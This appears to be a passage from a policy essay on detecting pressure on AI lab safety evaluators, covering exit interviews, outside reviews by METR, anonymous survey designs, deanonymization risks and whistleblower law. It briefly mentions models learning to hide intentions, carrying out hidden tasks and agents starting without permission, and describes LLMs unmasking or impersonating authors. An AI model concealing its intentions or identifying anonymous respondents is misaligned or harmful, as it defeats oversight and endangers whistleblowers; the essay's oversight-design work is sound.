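An AI lab keeps some influence over evaluators after they leave. An evaluator's next job is likely to be at one of a few rival labs, or at a testing organisation that depends on labs for access to their models. People there may know the evaluator's former colleagues, so the evaluator can lose an offer because of a private conversation, even if nobody writes a bad reference.

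Equity can also discourage candour. Labs pay staff partly in shares or similar units that vest, meaning that employees earn them in instalments over several years. An evaluator who expects a large instalment in March has a reason to say nothing until April. Even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale and lets former staff take part. A stock market listing reduces this pressure because leavers can eventually sell to anyone.

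Some employers also ask leavers to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Such an agreement can cover true statements, so an honest answer to the third question in the schedule above could break it.

The best-known case became public in May 2024, when Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused even though he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

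Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with such provisions and his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released them from non-disparagement terms unless the company had made the same promise in return. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

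The threat may have had an effect even though OpenAI never used it, because someone deciding in 2023 whether to talk to an interviewer knew about the clause but couldn't know whether the company would enforce it. Some fear remained even after people were released from the agreement. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. Six of them withheld their names, including two who had already left OpenAI.

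Since January 2026, California has barred developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting grave dangers to the authorities, but this protection does not extend to research interviews. A lab that wants candid exit interviews should therefore give each leaver a signed waiver beforehand. The waiver would name the interviewer, cover criticism of managers and of the evaluation process, and state that nothing the leaver says will affect their equity. The lab could still protect its trade secrets, since an interviewer can learn that someone deleted a paragraph without learning how the model works.

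### Interviews of current staff by outside reviewers

Outside reviewers can interview people who still work at a lab. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe, and it asked METR to review the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers tried to verify what the company told them. They first sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. They then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts differed.

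Anthropic posted an open call for knowledgeable volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them privately. An open call is better than letting management supply a list of names, though an employee with something awkward to report may be slow to answer an employer's invitation. METR could also approach other employees, which in principle made up for some of this reluctance.

METR managed to interview only one employee in this way, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers. The review also mentions "interviews with key employees", but some of these were calls in which staff answered METR's follow-up questions, so they supplied the company's evidence rather than testing it. The one interview shows that a knowledgeable person's beliefs matched what Anthropic had said, but it can't show that nobody else on the staff would have disagreed.

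The number of interviews matters a great deal if the reviewer wants to find out whether anything is wrong. Suppose that eight people in a team of 40 know of an attempt to soften a finding. A reviewer who interviews one person at random has an 80% chance of missing all eight. With 15 random interviews, the chance falls to about 1%. If each of the eight has only a 50% chance of admitting what they know, the reviewer has about an 18% chance of hearing nothing about the attempt. If the employer picks the 15, nobody can calculate the chance, because the employer could fill every place from the 32 people who don't know.

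METR learned something from its written questions that it had not learned from its single interview. Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar case from the following year. In answer to more than two dozen questions, Anthropic disclosed that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill at carrying out hidden tasks. Evidently, a specific question about a result can reveal a mistake without anyone having to accuse a colleague.

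Some later reviews also interviewed very few people. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, METR (2026) used benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one member of an Anthropic team that tracks AI research abilities. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have wider access, like an employee's, and set conditions for independence, including that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company had supplied six people with equipment and workspace. Working on site helps a reviewer learn whom to ask, but an internal evaluator may hesitate to describe pressure in the company's offices or in a message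 to a company-owned laptop.

METR's first long assessment under this kind of access drew on about fifteen staff interviews over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The interviews covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not pressure on evaluators. Readers can't tell how well the interviewees represented their colleagues without knowing who chose them. Reviewers also have careers to consider. One METR team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised Anthropic's redactions.

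METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic's redactions removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. The company can't veto METR's findings, as EconoTimes noted, but it decides which material falls within the agreed categories of sensitive information. An account of pressure would often be hard to separate from such material, because the dates, test names and scores needed to check it may also be commercially sensitive. The agreement gives readers some protection by allowing METR to reveal that Anthropic has made redactions and whether any finding depends heavily on the redacted material.

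OpenAI has been more cautious. It signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

An outside reviewer studying pressure would need somewhat different terms. The reviewer would draw names at random from a full list of the evaluation staff, including people who had recently left, and invite them without telling management who had been chosen. The interviews would take place away from the office and on the reviewer's own equipment. The reviewer would publish the number of people invited and the number interviewed along with the findings.

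## What can be measured, and kept anonymous, in a small team

Interviews can reconstruct what happened to one finding, but to learn how common pressure is, a lab has to survey its evaluators, and it may have only 40 of them. Suppose eight of the 40, or 20%, have been pressured. The table shows the standard error of each format's estimate, in percentage points, for this group and for two larger groups with the same true rate, assuming everyone answers honestly.

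| Format | 40 people | 150 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 6.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Hard garbling (g = 20%, independent draws) | 9.5 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Warner's randomized response (p = 0.75) | 15.1 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| List experiment | 28.9 | 14.8 | 5.7 |

These figures treat the respondents as a random sample from a much larger workforce. Hard garbling and Warner's method happen to produce almost the same share of recorded "yes" answers here (36% and 35%), so with 40 people the share has a standard error of about 7.5 points under either. To turn the share into an estimate, the researcher divides by 0.8 under garbling, which increases the error by a quarter, and by 0.5 under Warner's formula, which doubles it.

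The list figures use a variance of 0.75 for the ordinary counts and a covariance of 0.025, the averages Blair and colleagues found in real lists. With 40 people, a list estimate could easily fall anywhere from minus 37% to 77%.

The more precise formats also reveal more about each person. If a manager obtains the file, a recorded "yes" to a direct question is certain to reflect real pressure. The probability is 56% under this garbling and 43% under Warner's method, compared with 20% for a team member picked at random. Garbling's advantage in precision therefore comes partly from weaker protection. But if the system changed a third of the "no" answers instead of a fifth, a recorded "yes" would reflect real pressure 43% of the time, as under Warner's method, and the standard error for 40 people would still be lower, at 11.8 points compared with Warner's 15.1.

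### When all 40 answer

If the 40 evaluators are the whole team and all of them reply, the survey has missed nobody. A direct question then has no sampling error, and eight honest "yes" answers mean exactly eight people. The indirect formats still have the noise that they add on purpose:

- Warner's method keeps an error of about 13.7 points, because each answer still depends on a private roll.
- Independent garbling keeps about 7.1 points. The system gives each of the 32 "no" answers a one-in-five chance of becoming a "yes", so the number of false complaints typically varies by two or three.
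- Blocked garbling keeps about 3.2 points, according to the formula that Boudreau and colleagues derived, because the system assigns exactly eight automatic complaints.
- The list experiment keeps all 28.9 points. As Blair, Coppock and Moor's *Supplementary Materials for When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* shows, the formula measures the error from randomly choosing who sees the long list, and that choice remains random when everyone answers.

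Blocked garbling also guarantees a minimum number of real complaints. If the file contains 14 complaints and the system added at most eight, at least six people had real complaints, provided nobody invented one.

These differences matter even more when a lab wants to know whether a reform worked. Suppose the number of pressured evaluators falls from eight to four, a drop of 10 percentage points. With blocked garbling, the lab would probably notice the drop, because it would be about two and a half times the standard error of the change. With independent garbling, even a drop from eight to zero could be due to chance. With Warner's method, the rate would have to fall by about 38 points for the lab to detect the change, which is impossible when it starts at 20%.

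An exact count still describes only the period the survey covered. If three fewer evaluators report pressure this quarter, managers may have changed their behaviour, or there may have been no difficult launch.

### How much hiding would justify the noise

Indirect formats add noise, so they are more accurate than a direct question only when direct answers are biased enough. Assuming everyone answers honestly under the indirect format, the next table shows how large that bias must be, in percentage points, before each format has a lower root mean square error than the direct question.

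| Format | 40 people | 150 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard garbling (independent draws) | 8.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Warner's randomized response | 14.7 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| List experiment | Never | 14.7 | 5.6 |

When the true rate is 20%, a direct question can understate it by at most 20 points, which happens if every pressured evaluator denies being pressured. A list experiment with 40 people is so noisy that it would be less accurate than the direct question even then. With 40 people, garbling would be more accurate than the direct question if at least 40% of the pressured evaluators denied the pressure, and Warner's method would be if about 73% did. With 1,000 people, garbling would be more accurate if at least 7% denied it.

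When all 40 team members reply, each false "no" lowers the direct question's result by 2.5 percentage points. Blocked garbling does better than asking directly once two of the eight pressured evaluators deny the pressure, independent garbling once three do, and Warner's method once six do. It seems plausible that fear would lead two of the eight to deny it, so blocked garbling is a serious option even for a very small team.

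Garbling probably won't make everyone honest, though. In the Bangladeshi factories, it raised reports of threats by 45%. If four of the eight evaluators would admit to pressure when asked directly, a 45% increase would bring that to about six. The direct result would then be 10 points too low, while the garbled estimate would typically be off by about 6 points, counting both its remaining bias and its noise. Garbling would still be the better choice, but by a smaller margin than the table shows.

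### What zero reports rule out

Managers may take a survey with no reports of pressure as proof that there was none. How much it proves depends on how many people answered and how they came to be asked. If n people are a random sample from a large workforce and all answer honestly, the highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. At any higher rate, a result of zero would occur less than 5% of the time.

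| Result | Most pressure that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| No reports from 12 people sampled from a large workforce | 22% |
| No reports from 40 people sampled from a large workforce | 7% |
| No reports from 12 people drawn at random from a team of 40 | 7 of the 40 |
| No reports from all 40, if each pressured person has an even chance of denying it | 4 of the 40 |
| Independent garbling of all 40, with eight recorded complaints (an estimate of zero) | 5 of the 40 |
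| Blocked garbling of all 40, with only the eight automatic complaints | 1 of the 40 |

Twelve "no" answers are therefore compatible with one evaluator in five having come under pressure. If those 12 people were the whole team, the same result would mean that nobody had, but only if they all answered honestly. If everyone is too afraid to report pressure, zero reports are compatible with any amount of it, and the formula can't show whether a lab is in that position.

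### People who don't reply

Missing replies can add more uncertainty than any of these formats. Suppose that 28 of 40 evaluators reply and four of them report pressure, a rate of 14% among those who replied. The rate for the whole team could be anywhere from 10% (4 of 40), if none of the other 12 came under pressure, to 40% (16 of 40), if all of them did. The width of this range equals the share who didn't reply, here 30 percentage points, so a lab that wants to narrow it to 10 points needs 36 replies.

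The true rate is unlikely to be at either end of the range. Pressured evaluators may be afraid to reply, or people with nothing to report may not bother. A lab can publish a narrower range if it states the assumption behind it. For example, if evaluators who did not reply are at most twice as likely to have been pressured as those who did, the upper bound falls from 40% to about 19%.

The garment survey shows how wide the bounds can be in a careful study. About 13.5% of the workers in its garbling group reported threats, but the interviewers reached only 63% of the people they tried to recruit. The rate among everyone they tried to recruit could in principle be anywhere from about 8% to 46%. The upper figure is far-fetched because nearly all of the missing workers were unreachable by phone rather than unwilling to take part. In an AI lab, where the survey reaches everyone, nonresponse is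 harder to dismiss as a failure to make contact.

Some people return a survey but skip the question that matters. In the US government's annual staff survey, a response counts if the employee answers at least 25% of the questions, according to NIH's *How the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Stays Confidential* (2019). Under such a rule, an evaluator who stopped at the questions about pressure could still count as a respondent. A lab should therefore calculate the bounds separately for each question.

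Reminders help, but whoever sends them has to know who hasn't replied. An evaluator can send the completed questionnaire to one address and a signed note saying "I have replied" to another, which keeps the names separate from the answers. Managers shouldn't see the list of names either, because if 39 of 40 people have replied, the one who hasn't will stand out.

### Small groups and subtraction

Survey operators usually protect respondents by hiding results for small groups. The federal survey gives NIH results by work unit, in units of ten. The Partnership for Public Service, which runs its own survey of federal employees, doesn't share results for demographic groups with fewer than 30 respondents. Commercial software often sets a lower minimum. Viva Glint, an employee survey product, has a default minimum of five, which an employer can reduce to three, according to Microsoft's *Manage Viva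 Glint confidentiality thresholds*.

If results are reported only for groups of at least ten people, a team of 40 can be divided into at most four groups. A minimum of 30 allows only a single figure for the whole team. When every member of a group says "yes", the total reveals everyone's answer, however large the group is.

A reader can also work out a hidden result by subtracting one published figure from another. If one table shows that eight of 40 evaluators reported pressure and another shows that seven of the 39 in London did, the one evaluator outside London must have reported it. To prevent this, survey software may hide a second group's result as well as the small group's. Culture Amp's *Confidentiality protections in reporting* describes a default setting that does this when a group has only one participant, and a stricter option that does it for every group below the minimum size.

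Hiding a second group doesn't always help. Microsoft's *Understanding Viva Glint confidentiality* gives an example with 14 responses, one from each of two groups and six from each of two others. The software hides the two single responses but shows both groups of six and the combined score, because the hidden responses add up to the required minimum of two. Suppose the question is about pressure and three of the 14 people say "yes", with none in the first group of six and one in the second. Both hidden people must then have said "yes", so a manager who knows who they are learns how each of them answered. Rounding the scores would make this harder, but might not prevent it with numbers this small.

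Live dashboards create the same problem over time. If the display changes from three reports among 11 people to four among 12 just after a manager sees someone finish the survey, the manager knows what that person answered. A lab should publish no results until the survey closes.

Job titles and other background details divide the team further. Four specialisms, three levels of seniority and two offices make 24 combinations, so 40 evaluators would average fewer than two per combination, and many would be the only person in theirs. A few ordinary facts can identify someone even in a large population. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans. A questionnaire for 40 people should probably not ask for any background details.

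### Comments that identify their author

A comment box can undo all this protection, because colleagues can recognise each other's writing and AI models can now identify who wrote a comment from its style.

The most relevant evidence comes from machine-learning peer reviews, which many AI evaluators also write. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Given one review at a time, with no internet access, list of candidates or other writing samples, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of them.

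The model did best with people whose writing it had probably seen in training. It identified the author of 76% of reviews by people it rated very familiar, and none of those by people it rated completely unfamiliar. A well-published evaluator is therefore much easier to recognise than a new graduate with no online writing.

Longer texts are also easier to trace to their authors. In a smaller set of private reviews, Fable 5.2 named the author of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write, although those summaries came from just two people. *AuthBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with a small open model, whose top five guesses included the right match for 13.5% of short texts and 54% of very long ones. A 30-word survey comment gives a model much less text to work with than a review does.

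However, an employer has a list of suspects, which Fable 5.2 did not have. Lermen and colleagues point out that a smaller pool of candidates makes identification easier. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a method that used a much older model and one writing sample per author, and picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time. An AI lab could compare a comment with thousands of each evaluator's messages and reports. None of these experiments tested a short comment from one of 40 colleagues, so the risk is uncertain, but evaluators would be right to worry about it.

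What people write about can identify them even if their style doesn't. In December 2025, Anthropic published partly redacted interviews about AI with 125 scientists. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) matched the projects they described to published papers. Lermen and colleagues then ran an AI agent with web search on 33 of the interviews. They judged that it had correctly identified nine of the scientists and misidentified two. The agent cost $1 to $4 per profile. Nobody could confirm all the matches, because the scientists' identities remain secret.

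*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people who had identified themselves online. The best AI systems named the right person in about 48% of them. The paper then tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one system had already identified the person. Software that masked the names of people, places and organisations reduced average accuracy only from 75% to 62%, and at least one system still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. Removing the phrases that a trained model marked as most revealing reduced the average to 35%. These people had unusually large public footprints, but a manager knows things about an evaluator's work that no search engine can find, such as who was on shift when a test failed.

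Rewriting a comment with AI makes its author somewhat harder to identify. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of the private reviews, the accuracy of two other attempts at identification fell from about 41% to 15%. They did not try this against Fable 5.2, the strongest model in their study. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, also reduced identification by guiding the rewriting with an AI agent's explanation of what gave an author away. An evaluator who rewrites a comment with the company's own AI tools may leave the original in the company's logs.

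Wrong guesses are also dangerous. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence in its guess about who wrote a public text, it was right 87% of the time, so about one in eight of those guesses named the wrong author. A manager who acted on a wrong guess could punish someone who had said nothing. Someone could also cause such a mistake deliberately by imitating another person's writing. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users it knew well and could identify from their real comments. For 45% of those users, the model then attributed at least one of two imitations to the person it had imitated.

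The simplest remedy is to drop the comment box and offer only fixed answers. The lab loses details it might have used to check an incident, but an interviewer can ask for those if the evaluator consents. If a lab insists on comments, someone outside the lab should read them and pass on only a summary of points several people made.

### Devices, timing and repeated surveys

Answers to a survey without names can still be traced to people who used a company laptop. Network records may show who opened the survey, when, and for how long, and anyone who has both those records and timestamped answers can match them. For the federal survey, the Office of Personnel Management emails the questionnaire, and the data don't pass through NIH's servers or stay on them. The Partnership for Public Service urges employees to respond outside official working hours. An evaluator should ideally use a personal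 phone on a home connection, and the survey system should discard exact times.

Follow-up questions can also reveal who reported pressure, though less obviously. If only those people see a page asking who applied the pressure, they will take longer and their devices will exchange more data with the server. Encryption hides what they write, but not necessarily how many pages they load. The survey should show everyone the same pages, with an option such as "this did not happen".

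Some commercial survey products keep employees' names linked to their answers. 15Five says that responses to its engagement surveys are confidential, not anonymous, and are linked internally to employee accounts. Its exit surveys have no minimum group size. Administrators can see individual responses, and managers can too if the employer turns on a certain setting. If a lab used the default exit survey to ask about pressure, a departing evaluator's answers could be shown to the manager they were about.

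Linking a person's answers across repeated surveys undoes the protection of both randomized response and garbling. The table shows how quickly the chance that an evaluator is really under pressure rises when they are recorded as a "yes" every quarter. It assumes that 20% of the team are under pressure throughout and that each round uses fresh random draws.

| Recorded "yes" answers in a row | Hard garbling (g = 20%) | Warner (p = 0.75) |
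|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 43% |
| 2 | 86% | 69% |
| 3 | 97% | 87% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% |

After a year of quarterly surveys, the protection is almost gone. The lab could instead assign an automatic "yes" to the same people every time, so that repeated surveys revealed nothing more about anyone whose experience stayed the same. But any change from "no" to "yes" would then have to be genuine, which would expose evaluators who reported new pressure, the very thing the lab wants them to report. It is safer to make a new random draw each round and destroy anything that links one round to the next, so that the lab can follow the team's rate but not any individual's history.

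### Pooling and encrypted counting

A lab can reduce noise by combining teams, but several labs would have to cooperate to reach the larger sizes in the first table. Three labs with 50 evaluators each could form a group of 150, for which garbling with independent draws has a standard error of 4.9 points, about half the figure for 40 people. An outside holder would publish only the combined result, which would protect the evaluators but also hide which lab had the problem. If the rates were 5%, 5% and 50%, the published average of 20% would overstate the problem at two labs and understate it at the third.

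Pooling over time keeps the result within one lab. If all 40 evaluators answer in each of four quarters, the noise in the yearly average is about 3.5 points for independent garbling and 1.6 for blocked garbling, half that of a single quarter. The lab must wait a year for the result, and may release several models in that time. It should avoid publishing a new four-quarter average every three months. Each new average adds one quarter and drops another, so a reader who knows the first few quarters can work out the rest by subtraction.

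Better list experiment designs can't replace pooling. With 40 people, even a double list experiment would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The most effective improvement Blair and colleagues found cut the variance by 88%, but it required outside information, in that case official vote totals, and labs have no comparable record of how many evaluators have been pressured.

Encrypted tallying adds no noise. In one version, called secret sharing, each evaluator's device records "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, splits that value into three random-looking numbers, and sends one to each of three separate organisations. A "yes" might become 412, 873 and 716. These add up to 2,001, and the system keeps only the last three digits, 001. Each organisation adds up the numbers it receives from all 40 evaluators and publishes its sum. The last three digits of the combined sums give the number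 of "yes" answers. No organisation can recover an individual answer unless all three cooperate.

For a team of 40, this would give the exact number of "yes" answers to a direct question without creating a file of individual answers that a manager could obtain. Evaluators would have to trust the software on their devices and believe that the three organisations wouldn't collude. The software would also need to check that each hidden answer was 0 or 1, because otherwise one person could submit a 5 and be counted as five victims. Even with encryption, the total can reveal individual answers. If all 40 evaluators said "yes", for example, their managers would know how each of them had answered. The lab would therefore still need to avoid reporting totals for small groups or in overlapping tables.

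## Running the exercise in an AI lab and acting on the result

A lab that wants to survey its evaluators about pressure can learn from an existing survey of AI staff. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, is running it for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers what concerns staff might raise, what stops them, how their employers assess concerns, and which channels they can use. The core questions take five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions.

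Every question is optional, including the one about who the respondent works for. This protects respondents, but AIWI won't be able to calculate a rate for a lab whose staff leave that question blank. AIWI doesn't intend to compare companies anyway.

AIWI has no staff lists, so it has to check that respondents work at these labs. It recruits through channels that give an initial indication of who people are, asks about trivial details that only insiders should know, and removes answers that contradict each other. These checks would probably stop a prankster, but not someone who recently left a lab or a well-informed journalist. A lab surveying its own staff can avoid the problem by supplying a staff list, which also makes it possible to count how many people didn't reply.

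AIWI's privacy promises are inconsistent. It offers "no metadata collection", but tells respondents on the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" and odd navigation patterns to catch impostors. Both statements could be true if AIWI records how long a response took and nothing about the device. But even timing can identify someone, and an evaluator who notices the contradiction may leave without responding. It would be less reassuring but more believable to make a specific promise, such as "we record the minutes you spend on each page and delete them after 30 days".

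AIWI also invites people to book an interview under an email alias. One alias it suggests, adding "+survey" to a Gmail username, hides nothing because the original username is still in the address. Some of its other suggestions, such as a random forwarding address, do work.

AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published results by early December 2026; the latest publication on its *Research and News* page dates from July. In an earlier AIWI survey, most of the lab insiders who answered didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, the notes to a podcast interview with AIWI's founder. About half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious concern. That doubt is another reason to ask evaluators about specific acts and leave the judging to someone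 else.

### What labs say their policies cover

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, asked five companies about their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies explicitly covered "pressure to compromise safety standards or suppress safety concerns". xAI selected only violations of laws and regulations, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer this part of the questionnaire.

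The same three companies said staff could report anonymously, with technical measures to protect their identity. xAI allowed anonymous reports but specified no such measures. OpenAI and xAI had no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. None of the four that answered said its policy set out concrete remedies, such as reinstatement or compensation, for someone who suffers retaliation.

These are the companies' descriptions of their own rules, so they don't show how the companies would handle a real complaint. But three of the labs already treat pressure as something staff may report, which makes it harder for them to refuse a survey on the grounds that pressure isn't a proper subject for one.

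### What the law requires

None of the four main sets of rules for frontier developers, in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, requires a lab to ask its evaluators about pressure. The EU's rules come closest. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

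Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code gives seven examples of what would indicate one. The fourth is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. A lab could satisfy this indicator without learning anything about pressure, because an evaluator may feel comfortable raising concerns and still be asked to soften a finding. Another indicator, that staff who assess risks have enough independence to do so without bias, is more relevant, but the code doesn't suggest how to measure it.

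California's SB 53 relies on staff to come forward. Large developers must give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Staff can use it to report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that "catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An evaluator whose director wants one paragraph toned down could seldom show that so much was at stake. The law's extra protection for reporting dangers covers staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That seems to include most evaluators, though the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope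 ambiguous.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no provisions for whistleblower channels, audits or staff surveys. It bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and lets the state office that administers it consider further reporting requirements. That office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has broad rulemaking powers, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office might be able to ask for survey results without a new law.

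Illinois goes further with a law the governor signed on 6 July 2026, the first in any state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its whistleblower duties start in January 2027 and its audits a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill's text requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail and gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). An auditor could reasonably treat a survey of evaluators as a test of those controls, though nothing requires this.

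These protections leave a gap for surveys. Illinois protects staff who disclose dangers to state or federal authorities, or to people in the company with authority over them or power to investigate, but not to a university running a survey. The bills before Congress that Sayidali and colleagues discuss would require only a "substantial and specific" danger, but a request to soften one sentence might not meet even that standard. As with exit interviews, evaluators would therefore need the lab's written permission.

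### Who runs the survey and who sees the answers

The board committee that oversees safety should commission the survey, because employees may use it to accuse the executives who would otherwise commission it. The contract could follow the Illinois audit rules, under which neither party may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the findings. The contract should also cover several surveys, so that the outside holder doesn't lose the next job by reporting an awkward result.

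Recent events at OpenAI show why staff will want written permission before they answer. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), which AIWI founder Koch wrote with two co-authors, reports that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in autumn 2026 that commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and they dispute this. Koch campaigns against leaving labs to police themselves and is not a neutral source on who was right. Whoever was right, an evaluator could conclude from the dismissals that talking to outsiders can be dangerous.

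The lab can model its permission on the waiver for exit interviews, adding a promise not to try to identify respondents or punish them. AIWI would be a poor choice to hold the data from a lab's official survey, because managers could dismiss the results as campaigning, as the FDA did with the 2006 survey of its scientists. Results from a university survey institute with no position on AI policy would be harder to dismiss. The institute should delete individual answers soon after the results are final, because a court might order even an independent body to hand over records it still has.

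The board committee, the executives and the evaluators should all receive the results at the same time. If executives see them a week early, they can use that week to settle on an interpretation and start asking people what they meant.

Surveying evaluators about ten days after a release decision is a reasonable compromise. Before the decision, they have a reason to exaggerate if they want to stop the launch, or to keep quiet if they want it to go ahead. A few months later, they will have forgotten details. Ten days after the decision is still too late to affect that model, so urgent dangers need a separate channel. The survey should also cover decisions not to release a model, since somebody may have pushed hard for the launch and lost. Managers may behave unusually well during a launch if they know a survey will cover it. To prevent this, the holder could choose two decisions a year at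 random and announce each choice only after the lab has made the decision.

The lab should publish the questions and the thresholds for action beforehand, and afterwards the number of people invited, the number who replied, the counts and what it did in response. A percentage alone is easy to misread. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a marketing agency's finding that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent on safety concerns. But the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns, so the figure would also count someone who kept quiet about an inflated benchmark score. It therefore doesn't measure silence about safety specifically, or pressure on evaluators.

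### What a company can do without a veto

Anthropic had a right of approval when METR reviewed its reports in the past. METR secured better terms for its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission, not pressure on staff, but its terms show how much influence a company can have over an outside check.

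According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, but any of them could withdraw silently at any time before approving the use of its non-public information. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it needs good relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. For instance, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

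In a survey about pressure, a lab that quietly withdraws could do more damage than one that redacts results. Suppose four labs of equal size take part, and 5%, 5%, 10% and 40% of their evaluators report pressure. If the fourth lab sees its own result and quietly leaves, the published average falls from 15% to under 7%, even though every figure in the report is correct. The contract should therefore require the holder to announce any withdrawal that happens after the first invitations go out. Agreeing in advance on which counts to publish would also leave very little for the lab to redact.

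### A plan for 40 evaluators and 1,000 colleagues

In a lab with 40 evaluators and 1,000 other technical staff, for example, the holder would invite all 40 evaluators, including contractors and anyone who has left since testing began, and a random 300 of the others. These 300 provide a comparison, and they may have been pressured to play down concerns of their own. A high response rate is also easier to get from 300 people than from 1,000.

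Each evaluator answers one main question, about a named model and period:

"Did anyone with authority over you ask you, even once, to shorten or drop a planned test without giving a technical reason, to describe a result more mildly when it had not changed, or to repeat a test only because the result looked bad?"

Because the question combines the acts, a "yes" doesn't reveal which one took place. The other 300 answer a similar question about leaving out or playing down a safety concern. The holder records the answers with blocked hard garbling at 20%, so if everyone replies, exactly eight evaluators and 60 of the others get an automatic "yes". Each person gets only one garbled question because asking several would undermine the protection. The survey doesn't ask about premature sign-off because the test logs can show it.

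Everyone is also asked two questions whose answers are not garbled. The first is whether they know how to raise a concern, which also gives the lab evidence for the EU code. The second is whether anyone discouraged them from taking part or told them what to answer. The holder reports answers to the second question only as a total for all 340 people.

The lab bases its response on how many complaints the file contains above the automatic number.

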